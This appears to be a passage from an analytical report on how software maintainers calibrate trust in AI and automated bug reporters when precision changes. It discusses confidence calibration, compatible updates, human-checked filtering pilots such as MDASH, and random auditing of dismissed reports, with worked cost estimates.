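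The experiment is good evidence that confidence figures help when they are informative, but it doesn't show what happens when they are wrong, which an unannounced change can easily cause. Suppose a checker has a precision of 50% overall and correctly gives one kind of warning a confidence of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Real flaws then become rarer, and overall precision falls to 20%. The odds for every warning fall by a factor of four, so the correct confidence for the same warning is now 50%. Unless the developers recalibrate the checker on recent cases, it will still display 80%. A programmer who trusts that figure will have less reason to look for a change than one who sees no figure.

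Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, varied a model's stated accuracy, its displayed confidence and the accuracy that people observed. Displayed confidence affected how accurate people believed the model to be, but stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether they followed it, especially once they had seen its results. This offers some protection against inflated confidence if reviewers find out whether reports were correct.

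### Prompting reviewers whose trust seems wrong

Another approach is to prompt reviewers only when their behaviour suggests a problem. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had 116 people inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. For each inspection, they could use the drone's automatic detection, which became less reliable in bad weather, or look for potholes themselves. If someone kept using the automatic detection when they would probably have done better alone, the software gave a visual or audio cue to reconsider. The researchers tested four kinds of cue and found that simple cues presented at the right moment could significantly reduce overtrust.

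This is one of the few trials in which reliability changed while people were working. But the software could time its prompts correctly only because the experimenters had programmed how the weather affected the drone. After an unannounced change in a code checker's precision, nobody has that kind of information yet. Prompts based on precision measured before the change would encourage reviewers to keep trusting a checker that had got worse or keep doubting one that had improved.

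In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) adapted an AI assistant to how much people said they trusted it. Participants answered science questions or, if they were doctors, diagnosed patients from written symptoms. On each of 30 problems, they answered alone, saw the assistant's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and then rated their trust from 0 to 10.

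Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Trust itself may not explain all of this difference, because doctors who are unsure of their own diagnoses may both trust the assistant more and defer to it more often.

When people's trust was low, the researchers then had the assistant explain why its answer might be right, and when trust was high, why it might be wrong. This reduced mistakes in following or rejecting the assistant by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause before answering made them less likely to accept wrong answers, but no less likely to reject correct ones. Most of the tests used a simulated assistant, but the findings also held when a real language model gave the advice.

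The assistant responded to how much people trusted it, whether or not that trust was justified. If a code checker's precision rises from 50% to 95% and programmers come to trust it, arguments against its warnings will mostly target true ones. The method also requires people to rate their trust after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's interactions with the assistant instead, but their estimates were not accurate enough to identify very high or very low trust. Earlier experiments suggest that this will be hard to fix, because people's stated trust and their behaviour changed separately.

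### Keeping updates compatible with old habits

An update that improves a tool can make its users' decisions worse. Suppose a checker files 50 memory warnings and 50 configuration warnings a week. In the past, 96% of the memory warnings and 50% of the configuration warnings were true. A programmer who has learned this accepts every memory warning unchecked and investigates every configuration warning, so they wrongly accept two reports a week.

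An update then gives both kinds of warning a precision of 84%. Overall precision has risen from 73% to 84%, but the programmer still accepts every memory warning and so now wrongly accepts eight reports a week. The programmer could not detect this problem from the overall figure, so an announcement would have to give the precision of each kind of warning.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, and showed that an update which makes an AI more accurate can make the person and the AI together less accurate. They measure an update's compatibility as

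compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

If the old version got 80 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 85 right, including 70 of the original 80, compatibility is 87.5%. The ten cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong are the dangerous ones, because users have learned from experience to trust the AI on them.

Standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes prediction tasks. Bansal and colleagues therefore added an extra training penalty for errors on cases the old version had got right. This made updates more compatible but generally reduced their accuracy somewhat. Developers can choose the size of the penalty. Coverity's limit on how much its results could change per release had a similar purpose.

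Compatibility does not help reviewers who have stopped reading reports, because they will not see the improvement. It also favors existing users, who have formed habits around the tool, over new ones, who would be better off with the most accurate version. Developers can apply the penalty only to changes they make themselves, but precision can also fall without any change to the tool, because real flaws have become rarer.

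### Checking findings before filing them

The remedies described so far try to change how reviewers respond to a reporter, whereas filtering changes which reports they receive. In November 2026, GitHub and its owner Microsoft published the results of a pilot called Codename MDASH. According to GitHub's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 reports for six open-source projects.

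According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft AI model scanned the code, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each remaining problem was real, worked out how to fix it, and sent the project a private report. They spent about two days per project on these checks.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in an official release. So at least 56% of the reports described something maintainers thought worth changing. The reports' precision may be much higher, because some of the other 44 flaws were probably still waiting for a fix.

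商傳媒 reports comments from two maintainers, who both saw value in the approach. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said that the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to fixing them, which depended on maintainers' limited time. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting on a fix, and that reports with a tested suggestion were much more efficient.

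At that speed, maintainers would need between 50 and 99 hours to read the 99 reports, whereas reading even 2,000 raw findings would take them 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Checking the findings for two days for each of six projects comes to about 96 working hours if one researcher worked at a time, and about 670 if all seven did. The senders therefore spent between about one and seven hours per report delivered. This saves volunteers a lot of time, but it depends on a large company being willing to pay for the checking.

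The same tool has had similar results on a bigger project. Zhang (2026) writes in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* that Microsoft researchers used MDASH to file 59 reports with the kernel's developers, who had merged fixes for 38. The researchers demonstrated eight working attacks that would let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. Demonstrations like these help even a reviewer who misjudges the sender's precision.

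Neither example separates the effect of checking reports from the effect of suggesting fixes, and the MDASH pilot had no comparison group. GitHub was already funding all six projects, and the company that built the tool also ran the trial. A better test would randomly assign projects to receive checked reports with or without suggested fixes, then compare how many reports each group resolved.

People also can't check possible vulnerabilities as fast as AI models find them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months, but people had time to review only about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take nearly two years, even if the models found nothing new. Repairs are slower still. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws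 Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports one researcher's count of 217 fixed vulnerabilities after seven months of Project Glasswing, out of thousands reported. A filter with perfect precision would not have given maintainers more time to write fixes.

A filter can also discard real flaws, and no one will notice unless someone checks the discarded findings. If 2% of 2,900 discarded findings were real, the filter would have hidden 58 flaws, more than half the number of reports it let through.

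Reviewers may also come to rely on the filter. Suppose 10% of a scan's raw findings are true, but 90% of the reports sent after a human check are true. Maintainers learn to accept these reports readily. If the sender then drops the check to save money, the share of true reports falls to 10%, an 81-fold drop in the odds that a report is true, although the reports may look the same as before. Senders who check their findings could reduce this risk by saying in every report who confirmed the flaw and how.

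### Auditing dismissed reports

A team that distrusts a reporter can protect itself against the hot stove effect by investigating a random sample of the reports it would otherwise dismiss. This needs no cooperation from the reporter's developers, and it works whatever caused the change.

Suppose a checker files 50 reports a week. Its precision used to be 10%, so the team now dismisses all of them unread. An update then raises precision to 40% without notice. By the approximation in the statistics section, the team needs to investigate about ten reports to notice. If each takes 45 minutes, the middle of the ImageMagick maintainer's range, the audit looks like this:

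| Share audited | Reports audited per week | Hours per week | Weeks until the team notices | True reports missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 0.75 | 10 | 189 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 1.9 | 4 | 73 |
| 10% | 5 | 3.75 | 2 | 35 |
| 20% | 10 | 7.5 | 1 | 15 |

The team has to run the audit all year, not just in the weeks after the change, and auditing 10% takes 195 hours a year. Suppose precision rises like this about once a year, and missing a true report does as much harm as losing five hours of work. Audit time and the harm from missed reports then add up to the equivalent of about 370 hours a year with a 10% audit, compared with about 460 with a 5% audit and 470 with a 20% one, so 10% is close to the best choice. If missed reports are four times as harmful, the best share doubles to about 20%.

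These figures slightly overstate the time lost to audits, because reviewers find some real flaws even while precision is low. At 10% precision, auditing five reports a week would reveal about 26 flaws a year. But 45 minutes may be too little for a difficult report. At curl in 2025, a report took at least an hour and a half of the team's combined time, which would at least double the time needed for each audit.

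The delay depends on the number of reports the team audits, not the percentage. A small project that gets three reports a week and audits 10% of them would need about 32 weeks to notice the same improvement. It would do better to investigate all three, which takes little more than two hours a week and cuts the delay to about three weeks. A large company with 5,000 reports a week could notice within days by auditing one report in 500.

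If precision stayed at 10%, the five-a-week audit would wrongly signal a rise only about once every nine months, and the mistake would do little harm because the team would soon discover it.

Auditing also helps reviewers who read every report but have become too strict. Suppose precision rises from 20% to 80%, but the reviewer with a d′ of 2 keeps the threshold that was best at 20%. The share of reports that are true then rises from 77% to 98% among those the reviewer accepts, and from 9% to 61% among those the reviewer dismisses. One audited dismissal therefore provides about four and a half times as much evidence of the improvement as one accepted report.

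An audit can fail if the auditor isn't independent. Someone who knows that a colleague dismissed a report may look less carefully, and someone who dismissed it themselves may not want to find a mistake. The team could mix dismissed reports with accepted ones and give them to a person who doesn't know which are which. A report the auditor can't settle should count as undecided, not false, or the audit will repeat the bias it is supposed to detect.

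The team should keep the reports it dismisses, because the recent ones are worth rechecking once it notices a rise in precision. With the 10% audit, about 87 unaudited reports would have arrived between the update and its discovery. Investigating them all would take 65 hours and recover the 35 true reports the team had missed, which is less than two hours per true report.
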